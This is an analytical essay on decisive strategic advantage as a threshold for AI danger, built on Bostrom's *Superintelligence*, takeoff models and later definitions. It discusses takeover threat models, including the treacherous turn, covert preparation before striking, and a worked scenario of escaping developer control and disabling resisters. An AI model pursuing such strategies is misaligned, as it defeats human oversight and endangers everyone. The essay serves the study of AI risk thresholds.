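# Decisive strategic advantage as a threshold for danger from AI

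## Background: milestones, takeoff and what a danger threshold is for

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have usually placed the start of serious danger at some level of machine ability, such as the point where a machine thinks as well as a person, or much better. Another possible marker is decisive strategic advantage, a concept the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder, which might be a government, a company or an AI system, to achieve complete world domination. Under this marker, danger depends on the holder's power relative to everyone else, and intelligence matters only so far as it contributes to that power.

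### What a danger threshold is for

Most technologies get safer as engineers find out what breaks and fix it in the next version. AI developers do the same. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. When somebody discovers a new one, the developer can patch it in the next model. This only works if there is a next model and the developer can still change it. CeSIA contrasts this with a system that could become too powerful to modify safely before the fixes are ready, in which case the developer might have to find every such weakness before release.

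Bostrom makes the same point more starkly about superintelligence, writing that "we will only get one chance" because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing what it wants. Other writers use the term "first critical try" for the first attempt at which failure would be irrecoverable. A danger threshold marks the point beyond which people can no longer recover from mistakes and learn from them, so precautions have to be in place before anyone reaches it.

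The main reason for developers not to take every precaution from the beginning is cost. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes the interest of companies and governments in "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment if they are not. The paper works through a case in which AI models might spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The protections are difficult and expensive, so they are tied to a particular capability to spare developers whose models pose no such risk.

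A threshold can fail in more than one way. If it sits far below the real danger, people take precautions they do not yet need and will probably start to ignore it. If it sits above the danger, it is useless. Even a perfectly placed threshold does little good if nobody can tell that they are approaching it. This last failure is especially worrying because, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rapid AI progress could force decisions much faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

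### The older milestones

The idea that thinking machines might take control is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He was predicting a process and gave no definite level of ability at which this would happen.

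The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition comes from a passage in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that Bostrom and many others quote. Good reasons that, because designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design a better machine than itself. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

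Good did not offer this definition chiefly as a danger threshold. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from Good. The forecast was wrong, but the definition lasted. It is so demanding that a machine which outdid every chemist and programmer alive but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would not qualify. Yet Good's argument depends on only one intellectual activity, the design of machines, so a system well short of ultraintelligence could start the process he describes if it were strong in that area.

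Human-level machine intelligence is a lower bar, and it became a common reference point for forecasts. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports define it as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The combined median estimates were a 10% chance of reaching it by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom cautions that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He also thought the respondents put too little probability on late dates.

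A more serious difficulty is that some AI researchers, in published interviews from the same period, found "human level" ill-defined or misleading. Machines do not acquire abilities in the same proportions as humans. Bostrom's example is a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old child but at the speed of TextRunner, a research program that processed 500 million web pages. Such a machine would know much less than an adult but think much faster, so it might be roughly as good as a human at solving problems. Then, within a few weeks, it masters everything in the Library of Congress and is far beyond human level. Participants in an online reading group on the book doubted this example. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, the group's post on takeoff, one of them asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way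 up to human level. That seems right as a criticism of the sudden jump, but the machine's abilities would still be uneven, and a machine with uneven abilities has no single moment at which it "becomes human-level".

Superintelligence is the third of the older milestones, and Bostrom gives it an ordinary and a strong sense. In the ordinary sense, it is an intellect that thinks far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is good only at chess. Bostrom leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. A strong superintelligence is vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A machine could outclass any individual scientist or general and still fall short of what eight billion people can work out together, with their universities, companies and armies.

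### Takeoff and its three speeds

Takeoff is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom treats how long it lasts and when it begins as separate questions. Someone could believe that human-level machines are a century away and that superintelligence will follow within hours of their arrival.

Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff by what people would have time to do. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. The outcome could be settled before anyone notices anything unusual, so it depends on preparations that people made earlier. At the slower end of this range there might be time for a simple planned action, which he compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase". A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Governments could apply existing institutions and security systems to the problem but would not have time to build new ones, and a small group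 of insiders might keep the takeoff secret. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People would have time to negotiate treaties, train new experts and try different approaches one after another, and most of what they had prepared beforehand would be obsolete by the time it mattered.

The boundaries are rough. A takeoff of several weeks fits none of the three definitions, and in his next chapter Bostrom counts weeks as fast and "many years or decades" as slow.

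Writers on AI disagree about how fast a takeoff to expect. Bostrom concedes that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, because he expects the effort going into AI to rise sharply around the time it reaches human level, while further improvement stays fairly easy. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book and disagrees with it. It also mentions a review by the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

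Speed is also distinct from continuity, as CeSIA points out. Progress can be very rapid and still smooth, with each system only a little better than the one before. If progress is smooth, people can extrapolate from the last few systems to anticipate a threshold, although in a fast takeoff they would have little time to act on the result. A sudden jump could take AI from safely below a threshold to well above it with no measurement in between.

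### Bostrom's curve

Bostrom's summary figure plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced machine in existence against time. The curve starts low, rises slowly and then steepens.

The curve first reaches a horizontal line Bostrom calls the human baseline, which is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country. The takeoff begins here. The curve then reaches the crossover, after which the system's own actions, rather than the work of others, mainly drive its further improvement. The civilization baseline is higher up, where one machine equals the combined intellectual capability of humanity. The takeoff is complete when the curve reaches strong superintelligence.

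*Superintelligence 6* suggests that the drawing's shape is probably an example and not a prediction, and the order of the points is also partly a choice. Bostrom says only that a system "may" pass the crossover during the takeoff, and his definition does not require the crossover to come before the civilization baseline.

Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 level, even if people become more capable in the years that follow. This is sensible if the aim is to measure how long a climb takes, since a moving baseline would confuse the measurement. But it means that the figure has no line for what the rest of the world can do at the time. A machine that equals the humanity of 2014 might arrive in a world whose people have far better tools, including other machines nearly as good, or in a world without them. Its prospects of taking over would be very different in the two cases, even though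 its height on the curve would be the same.

### Singletons

Bostrom calls the world after a successful takeover a "singleton", though he also uses the term more broadly. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, and a moral code that has spread everywhere and enforces itself. A singleton can contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

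A decisive strategic advantage is a position that one actor holds. It need not lead to a singleton, which is an arrangement of the whole world, because the actor might decline to use the advantage. A singleton might also form gradually and by consent, without anyone having had the power to impose it.

Singletons matter to a discussion of thresholds because a bad one would be hard to correct. In a world of many states, a badly run state falls behind its competitors. Its people can emigrate, its neighbours may invade, and the example of better-run countries encourages reform. Bostrom observes that none of these correctives would operate in a bad singleton, and that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever. He also sees advantages, chiefly that a singleton could end arms races and solve other problems of global coordination, and he thinks one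 is more likely than not to form eventually.

### Ability and outcome

Ultraintelligence, human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence are capability milestones, defined by what a system can do. Decisive strategic advantage is a threshold defined by what an actor could bring about in the world as it stands, regardless of which abilities produce that outcome.

A boxer illustrates the difference. His trainer can measure the force of his punch in an empty gym, and the reading will be the same wherever he goes next. Whether he could beat everyone in a room also depends on who is there, whether they would fight him one at a time or together, and whether any of them has a gun. If he has the gun himself, he may not need to box well. His chances can also change while he does nothing, because a stronger fighter arrives or the two biggest men leave.

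A participant in the reading group's discussion suggested that an AI might be dangerous if it excelled in just one area critical to civilization, such as warfare or financial trading, and could outwit the people who tried to stop it. It could do this without passing any of the milestones of general intelligence. A superintelligent machine surrounded by equally capable rivals, however, might have no prospect of taking over.

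If the danger is that somebody could take over, then a threshold defined by the power to do so is in the right place almost by definition. But tests of an AI system measure only its own capabilities, and whether those are enough to take over also depends on everyone who might resist. People would have to estimate that from what they know of the others, or wait until someone tries. A threshold is useful only if people can act on it beforehand, and it is unclear whether they could recognize one defined by power in time.

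## From levels of intelligence to the power to take over

Bostrom introduces decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, which is about competition between AI projects. He asks whether the leading project could get far enough ahead to "dictate the future". A project has a DSA if it holds "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. He adds very little to this one-sentence definition, so readers have to infer the details from its wording and from how he uses the term later in the book.

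### The parts of the definition

A DSA belongs to an actor. Bostrom starts with projects, meaning the people who build and control an AI. In the next chapter he points out that a superintelligent machine might prevail against its builders as well as everybody else. A company with an obedient AI could therefore hold a DSA, but the AI might hold it instead if it stopped obeying.

It can be unclear whether a group counts as one actor. Bostrom imagines a hundred conspirators, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty might then do the same to the other twenty-five. Conspirators who foresee this have good reason not to begin, so it is doubtful that the hundred together have a DSA, even if they own all the necessary weapons. Many copies of one AI model working for different companies would raise the same problem, because they would form a single actor only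 if they acted together.

A DSA also depends on other people's capabilities. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. How other people would respond matters as much as what they own. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's post on Bostrom's sixth chapter, participants argued about an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers a significant part of the world's wealth. One replied that people would close the stock markets for good before they let a single trader dominate them. If so, the trader has no DSA, because its wealth is only useful while other people agree to honour it.

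Having a DSA is a disposition. An actor can have one for years without using it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Bostrom separates what a superintelligence could do from what it would do, and leaves the second question to a later chapter on motives.

Actual victories are only indirect evidence of a disposition to win. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of DSA, arguing that they were no fluke because a few hundred men had succeeded twice. Others answered that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to the victories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, thought the allies were no objection, since an AI taking over the world could have human allies too. That seems right, but two successes are rather weak evidence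 of how often the Spaniards would have won from the same starting position.

The definition also doesn't specify which abilities produce the advantage. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help a machine take over: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An agent has one of these only if it substantially outdoes the rest of civilization at the task, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. He defined the superpowers by tasks because he thought test scores would be uninformative. If someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, and it might just be a collection of programs for solving IQ tests. The superpowers are not part of the definition of DSA, so a government with a good enough army could have a DSA without any AI.

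### The definition as a probability

These parts fit together in a formula. An actor A has a DSA in a world W if

$$P(\text{A gains lasting control of the world} \mid \text{A tries, in W}) \geq p$$

Here W includes A's rivals, their defences, how they would react and anyone who might help A. The probability is the chance that the best attempt A is able to make would succeed, assuming A tries, and not A's success rate on the occasions when it would choose to try. A weak but cautious actor that attacked only on the rare days when it was sure to win would succeed nearly every time, but it would have no DSA on an ordinary day.

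Bostrom does not give a value for p. By "sufficient" he seems to mean that success is close to certain, but this could be a bad threshold for danger because some actors would try at much worse odds. He observes that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, and that an AI might have no such reluctance. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to never trying, 0 to trying and failing, and 100 to success. The expected value of trying is then 100 times the probability of success, so the AI prefers to try whenever that probability is above 1%. Such an AI would be dangerous long before it had a DSA, if having one requires near-certain success. For precautionary purposes, p should be the chance of a takeover that everyone else is unwilling to accept, which is presumably far lower than the odds a prudent general would want before attacking.

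He does not say how long control must last either. At the start of the chapter he asks about an "overwhelming and permanent lead", but near the end he describes using a temporary strategic advantage to set up a permanent singleton. The advantage need not last as long as the control it wins. A lead of one month might be enough if the leader could use it to make sure that nobody ever caught up. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may require being safe from future attacks as well as existing ones, and may therefore be much harder to achieve than destruction. A group that could start a devastating pandemic but could not rule the survivors would have no DSA.

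### How far Bostrom treats DSA as the start of danger

In the fifth chapter, Bostrom uses DSA to help answer whether the future will have one superintelligent power or several. He doesn't use it in an argument about catastrophe until the eighth. There he reasons that the first superintelligence might well get a DSA, that its final goals could be almost anything, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and remove threats, including people. He says bad goals matter much less in weak agents, because these are easy to control and can do little damage. DSA is therefore central to the argument, because an AI with bad goals can no longer be stopped once it has one.

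The same idea underlies Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough that human opposition is ineffective. But Bostrom never states as a general rule that danger begins at DSA, and in one place he sets the threshold lower. He writes that the damage can easily amount to an existential catastrophe if a system with a DSA misbehaves, "or if a misbehaving system is strong enough to gain such an advantage".

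Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on what counts as trying to take over. Suppose an AI would lose any open conflict today but could win one after six months of secretly acquiring money and computers. If nobody would notice in time to stop it, the AI is already dangerous. It already has a DSA if an attempt can include the six months of preparation, but not if an attempt has to be an immediate strike. On the second reading, a danger threshold set at DSA would come six months too late. The first reading is therefore better for a danger threshold, and it also fits Bostrom's takeover scenario, in which the AI prepares covertly before acting openly.

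### Bensinger's case against the older bars

Later readers were more explicit that DSA is what matters. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, argued for this in a 2018 online discussion about the speed of takeoff. He thought that "human-level intelligence", where Bostrom's takeoff starts, was a bad concept, and that superintelligence, where it ends, was not a strategically important place to draw a line.

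Bensinger considered superintelligence too high a bar for early artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of system that might begin to improve itself. Skill at designing machines would be enough to begin self-improvement, as in Good's argument. He considered superintelligence too low a bar for DSA, and a machine that outperforms each individual human may indeed be no match for all of them together. Strong superintelligence at least involves a comparison with humanity as a whole, but Bensinger found it arbitrary "when the thing we care about is DSA".

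Bensinger proposed two other thresholds. An AI reaches the earlier one when it can match the technical abilities of an average human engineer in at least one rich and messy area of real-world science. It reaches the later one when it is strong enough to prevent any competing AGI from being deployed. He therefore kept a capability milestone to mark the beginning of the process, but used a criterion of power to mark the end.

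His remaining complaint was that Bostrom's definitions are ambiguous between a fixed and a moving standard. The humans whom a superintelligence must greatly outperform might be those of 2014, those alive when the first AGI begins training, or those alive at the time of comparison, with whatever tools they then have. If the standard moves, an AI can keep improving and still fall short of superintelligence because everyone else is keeping pace. Bostrom fixes the baselines in his takeoff figure at their 2014 level, but his ordinary definition of superintelligence remains ambiguous. DSA avoids this ambiguity because W is the world as it is when the actor tries to take over, so the standard always moves.

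Another participant in the discussion expected that, if people had not solved the problem of aligning AI with human goals, they would be dead before machines were better than humans at everything. He did not argue for this forecast there. If it might be right, a threshold set at that level of ability could come too late to be useful.

### Davis's elephant

Bensinger's argument is about where on the scale of intelligence the danger lies. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

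Bostrom pointed out that humans dominate the Earth because of a fairly small improvement on the brains of other animals. Davis replied, in a passage that *Superintelligence 8* reproduces, that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant is much cleverer than a mouse but does not control the lives of mice.

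The link between intelligence and power may be weaker still if, as a comment in the reading group's discussion suggests, humans owe their position less to general intelligence than to specific improvements in storing and communicating knowledge, such as language and writing. An AI's power might then depend more on how well it retrieves and shares information than on how well it reasons. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence, which would make it hard to say how much power a given amount of intelligence brings.

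MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the review, objects that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made, such as that a superintelligence could "easily resist and outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people". The objection is fair, but it does not answer the elephant example. Bostrom did write that whoever controls the first superintelligence would probably have a DSA, and that prediction depends on how strongly intelligence is connected to power.

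The objection is much more damaging to a capability milestone than to DSA as a criterion. Placing the danger at superintelligence assumes that superintelligent machines would be powerful enough to take over, and if they aren't, the threshold is in the wrong place. The DSA criterion makes no assumption about how much intelligence a takeover requires. If Davis is right, machines will reach a DSA later than Bostrom expects, or never. But because the criterion leaves the required intelligence open, it doesn't by itself identify which machines to worry about.

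### Power when nobody is in the way

In the same chapter as the superpowers, Bostrom describes another threshold that depends on what an actor could achieve, the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds it if a patient system that understood existential risks, and faced no intelligent opposition or competition, could use those capabilities to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe.

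Bostrom thinks the threshold is quite low, although it sounds extremely high. A system does not need spacecraft at the beginning, because it can use the abilities it has to develop the ones it lacks. With no opponents, it can also go slowly and postpone any dangerous technology until it understands the risks. He concludes that present-day humanity would easily pass the threshold if it were united and wise, and he suggests that our ancestors of twenty thousand years ago, with their stone axes and bone tools, may already have passed it. One member of the reading group objected that people of that time were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern humans. Another answered that they had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

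A species with our technology could easily destroy itself, but Bostrom's definition rules this out by supposing a "wise" system, one that is patient and careful. According to Bostrom, humanity as a whole has had more than enough ability for a very long time. Yet no person or state has a DSA today, because much of the difficulty of taking over the world comes from the other people in it.

### One system in two worlds

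The opposition an AI faces can determine whether it is able to take over, even when the AI itself stays the same. Suppose a system is an expert hacker and a good strategist, runs on a fixed number of computers, and its test scores never change. To take over, it would have to escape its developer's control, then gather money and computing power without anyone stopping it, and finally disable everyone who could still resist.

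In the first world, power companies and banks run old software with known flaws, few people are watching for a runaway AI, and no other AI is nearly as capable as this one. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of escaping, a 90% chance of gathering what it needs if it escapes, and an 80% chance of completing the takeover if it does both. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 65%. In the second world, operators have fixed most of the flaws, and several rival AIs of nearly equal ability help look for intruders. If the corresponding chances there are 30%, 20% and 10%, the overall chance is 0.6%.

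These numbers are invented to illustrate the criterion. With p at 50%, the system has a DSA in the first world but not in the second. The rivals protect the second world only as long as they oppose the system, because if they joined it, they would become part of the actor.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because that world was completely unprepared. He would be surprised if this were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

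### Later definitions

Several later writers have tried to make Bostrom's definition more exact, in ways that are not equivalent. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, translated from a paper published in Japanese in 2018) defines a DSA as having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. This is harder to satisfy than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because an actor with a 99% chance of taking over fails if its opponents have a single move that it cannot counter, even one they would probably never think of. It is easier to satisfy in another respect, because an actor might be able to defeat every attack on itself without being able to conquer anyone.

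Takahashi also argues that a slight edge in predicting what opponents will do is not enough. Many prediction problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power helps little. If looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computation, an AI with a thousand times the computing power of its rival can predict only three steps further. He concludes that an actor needs orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be sure of keeping its position. However, the difficulty of some problems grows more slowly, and for those a larger computer gives a greater advantage than he allows.

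Patell and Guest (2026), writing about states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. They take this definition from forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks such an advantage unlikely. Bostrom left open how long the advantage must last, and requiring it to last indefinitely makes the condition much harder to meet. Patell and Guest also hold that a state with a DSA must be able to keep the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. A country that could conquer the world only by losing its largest cities might have a DSA in Bostrom's sense but not in theirs. An AI may meet this condition more easily than a government, since it has no cities to lose and might not value them if it did.

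The reference to preferred outcomes, by contrast, can lower the threshold. A country that wanted only to be left alone could secure everything it wanted with far less power than a would-be conqueror needs. The paper also does not keep strictly to "indefinitely". It suggests that rivals might expect an American DSA to be temporary, but by its own definition a temporary advantage would not be a DSA.

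In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale replaces domination with a more specific test. An actor has a DSA if it is able, and plausibly has the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. This is close to Bensinger's idea of preventing any competing AGI, and is easier to check than "complete world domination". Including political will is more questionable. pimpale reasons that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as a DSA, and gives the example of a disease engineered to kill 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might accept and a democracy would not. That is a sensible way to compare governments, whose limits are fairly well known. But people may not reliably know what an AI is willing to do, and if the definition includes willingness, they could conclude that an AI has no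 DSA merely because it has behaved well so far.

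## The crossover point: when an AI drives its own improvement

An AI that could not take over the world today might be able to later if it kept improving. Past the crossover on Bostrom's curve, most of that improvement would come from the AI's own work. The crossover could serve as an early warning of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if growth accelerates afterwards and people can tell when an AI has reached it, but neither condition is certain to hold.

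### The growth equation

Bostrom's model of takeoff rests on one equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here I is the system's intelligence. O is optimization power, the effort put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. As Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6*, the equation is true by definition. If a developer doubles its research effort and progress goes no faster, recalcitrance must have doubled. The equation can only be used to make predictions when combined with assumptions about how O and R will change.

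Optimization power comes partly from outside the system and partly from the system itself:

$$O = O_{\text{outside}} + O_{\text{own}}$$

The outside contribution to a system's improvement includes the work of its programmers, of chip designers, and of anyone who publishes useful research. Crossover is the point where the system's own contribution equals the outside one. If everyone else stopped work then, the system would keep improving at half the speed. For today's AI, "the system" has to mean a developer's whole line of models, because a language model mostly helps build its successor and does not rewrite itself.

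Like DSA, crossover depends on people as well as on the AI, but only on the people who help improve it. A program that only one hobbyist works on could therefore pass crossover while still weak.

### A worked example

Suppose outside effort is 10 units a year, the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence I, and I starts at 1. Crossover then comes at I = 10. How long that takes and what happens next depend on recalcitrance.

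If recalcitrance stays at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = 10 + I, and intelligence grows as 11eᵗ − 10. The system reaches crossover after about 0.6 years and I = 100 about 1.7 years later. If improvement gets harder in proportion to intelligence, so that R = I, the equation becomes dI/dt = 1 + 10/I. The system then reaches crossover after about 3 years, but takes another 73 years to reach I = 100. If improvement instead gets easier in the same proportion, so that R = 1/I, the system goes from crossover to I = 100 in about three weeks.

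| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Start to crossover | Crossover to I = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = I | dI/dt = 1 + 10/I | 3 years | 73 years |
| R = 1 | dI/dt = 10 + I | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| R = 1/I | dI/dt = I(10 + I) | 2 months | 22 days |

The rate of improvement doesn't jump at crossover in any of these cases. With constant recalcitrance, the system improves by 19.9 units a year just before crossover, at I = 9.9, and by 20.1 just after, at I = 10.1. When R = I, progress slows throughout, from 11 units a year at the start to 2 at crossover and 1.1 at I = 100, even though the system is by then doing 91% of the work of improving itself.

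Crossover can even be a misleading guide to which of two projects is ahead. Suppose a rival project has 20 units of outside effort and constant recalcitrance. It reaches its crossover, at I = 20, slightly later than the first project reaches its own. But it takes 1.7 years from the start to reach I = 100, while the first project takes 2.3 years.

### Bostrom's cases

Bostrom works through cases of this kind in a box on the kinetics of an intelligence explosion, and the philosopher David Thorstad recounts them in a critical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). If a system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, but the rate might be quite modest. To get more dramatic growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence.

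His reasoning starts from Moore's law, the historical tendency of computer hardware to double in capacity every couple of years. He imagines that roughly constant effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months before the system can help improve itself. Each doubling is a bigger gain than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must halve every time capability doubles. Once the system can help, its own effort adds to the outside effort. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles within 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

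These figures come out right if the clock starts at crossover. The time for intelligence to reach m times its crossover level is then

$$t = 18\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2m}{m+1}\right)\ \text{months}$$

As m grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2 and t approaches 18 months, so the system goes to infinity in the time it used to take to double. All growth beyond a thousandfold happens in roughly the last 19 hours.

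Thorstad rejects both historical assumptions behind this. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The effort was not constant either. He cites an economic study which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. If he is right, the history of hardware suggests that recalcitrance rises, and the argument for an 18-month explosion loses its main support.

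### Grace's ten steps

Bostrom's argument for a fast or moderate takeoff doesn't depend on that one model. Grace reconstructs the argument in ten steps, some of which are assumptions that he seems to need but does not state:

1. The growth of intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. The effort going into AI will increase after that.
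4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay high for a while before crossover.
5. Either a high ratio produces explosive growth before crossover, or crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort will rise ever faster along with the AI's own ability.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
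9. So AI will go from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So AI will probably go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years.

Grace, who rejects the argument, considers the fifth step the most controversial. A high ratio of effort to recalcitrance means fast progress, but many technologies progress fast for decades without exploding. Nor does people working hard on an AI give us reason to expect the AI to take over most of that work soon. If anything, the more work people do, the more the AI must do to reach crossover.

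Grace illustrates the difficulty with Google. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, its employees, who use it themselves, can make the next improvement sooner. But if they spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time, they save only 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. For Google to reach crossover, its products would have to do nearly everything for its employees, such as organizing their thoughts and driving them to work. Then a 10% improvement in all the products might make the employees almost 10% more productive. Grace finds this hard to imagine, though easier for Google than for most projects.

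The example dates from 2014, and a system that writes software does work much closer to its own development than a search engine does. But her question of how much faster the next improvement comes because of the last one is still the right one to ask about such a system.

A comment under the post complains that Bostrom doesn't quantify where crossover lies or how much he expects effort to grow. For one project to take over the world, either crossover must be unusually near or effort must grow unusually fast or far, and the commenter finds the chapter too qualitative to establish either. Funding and interest rise in many fields without any project outgrowing the rest of the world. Grace looked for evidence on what extra funding achieves. Spending on renewable energy research in rich countries jumped around 1980, but the measures of progress she could find showed surprisingly little response.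 She says this is a single example that she hadn't looked into closely.

The eighth step is as doubtful as the fifth. In the worked example with R = I, the system passes crossover in three years but then takes most of a century to become ten times more intelligent, because recalcitrance keeps growing.

### Crossover and criticality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the institute now called MIRI, uses a different threshold. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he compares self-improving AI to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. While k was below 1, the number of neutrons rose a little each time the team pulled out a control rod, then levelled off. Once k reached 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes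 until the team shut the reactor down.

The same arithmetic shows that crossover differs from self-sustaining growth. Suppose a source outside the reactor supplies 100 neutrons per generation and k is 0.9. The total settles at 1,000 neutrons per generation, of which the reactor itself produces 900. The reactor passed "crossover" when k was 0.5, yet the reaction is not growing and would die out without the source. An AI that did 90% of the work on its successor could be in a similar position, with each round of improvement too small to keep the process going without human researchers.

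Yudkowsky cautions that he is not arguing by analogy. Nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium, and an AI, unlike uranium, might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down. He sorts opinions about what will happen by their value of k. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and AI runs out of worthwhile improvements. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. No single AI would then reach crossover, even if AIs as a group did most of the research. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and one system can improve itself very quickly through software changes on existing hardware.

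### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad expects self-improvement to more or less fizzle out because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and those left are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields slowed.

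He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this problem, because new discoveries get harder to find no matter who is looking. He accepts that AI may be better at keeping up with a large body of knowledge, which is one thing that slows human researchers. But an intelligence explosion needs growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, and even a small decline in returns would add up over so many rounds of improvement.

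Some rapid growth does stop. Thorstad mentions a well-known model from 1960 in which the world's population, following the trend of the time, became infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

His evidence from AI itself is less convincing. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows why a claim like this depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, so a steady rise in Elo means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. One could describe the same chess programs as improving linearly or exponentially, and it isn't clear which description is more natural. The drug and semiconductor figures have less of this problem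 because they are counts.

### Returns to software research

An intelligence explosion can still happen despite diminishing returns if the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out when this holds for AI that can do all the research needed to improve its own software, with a fixed amount of hardware.

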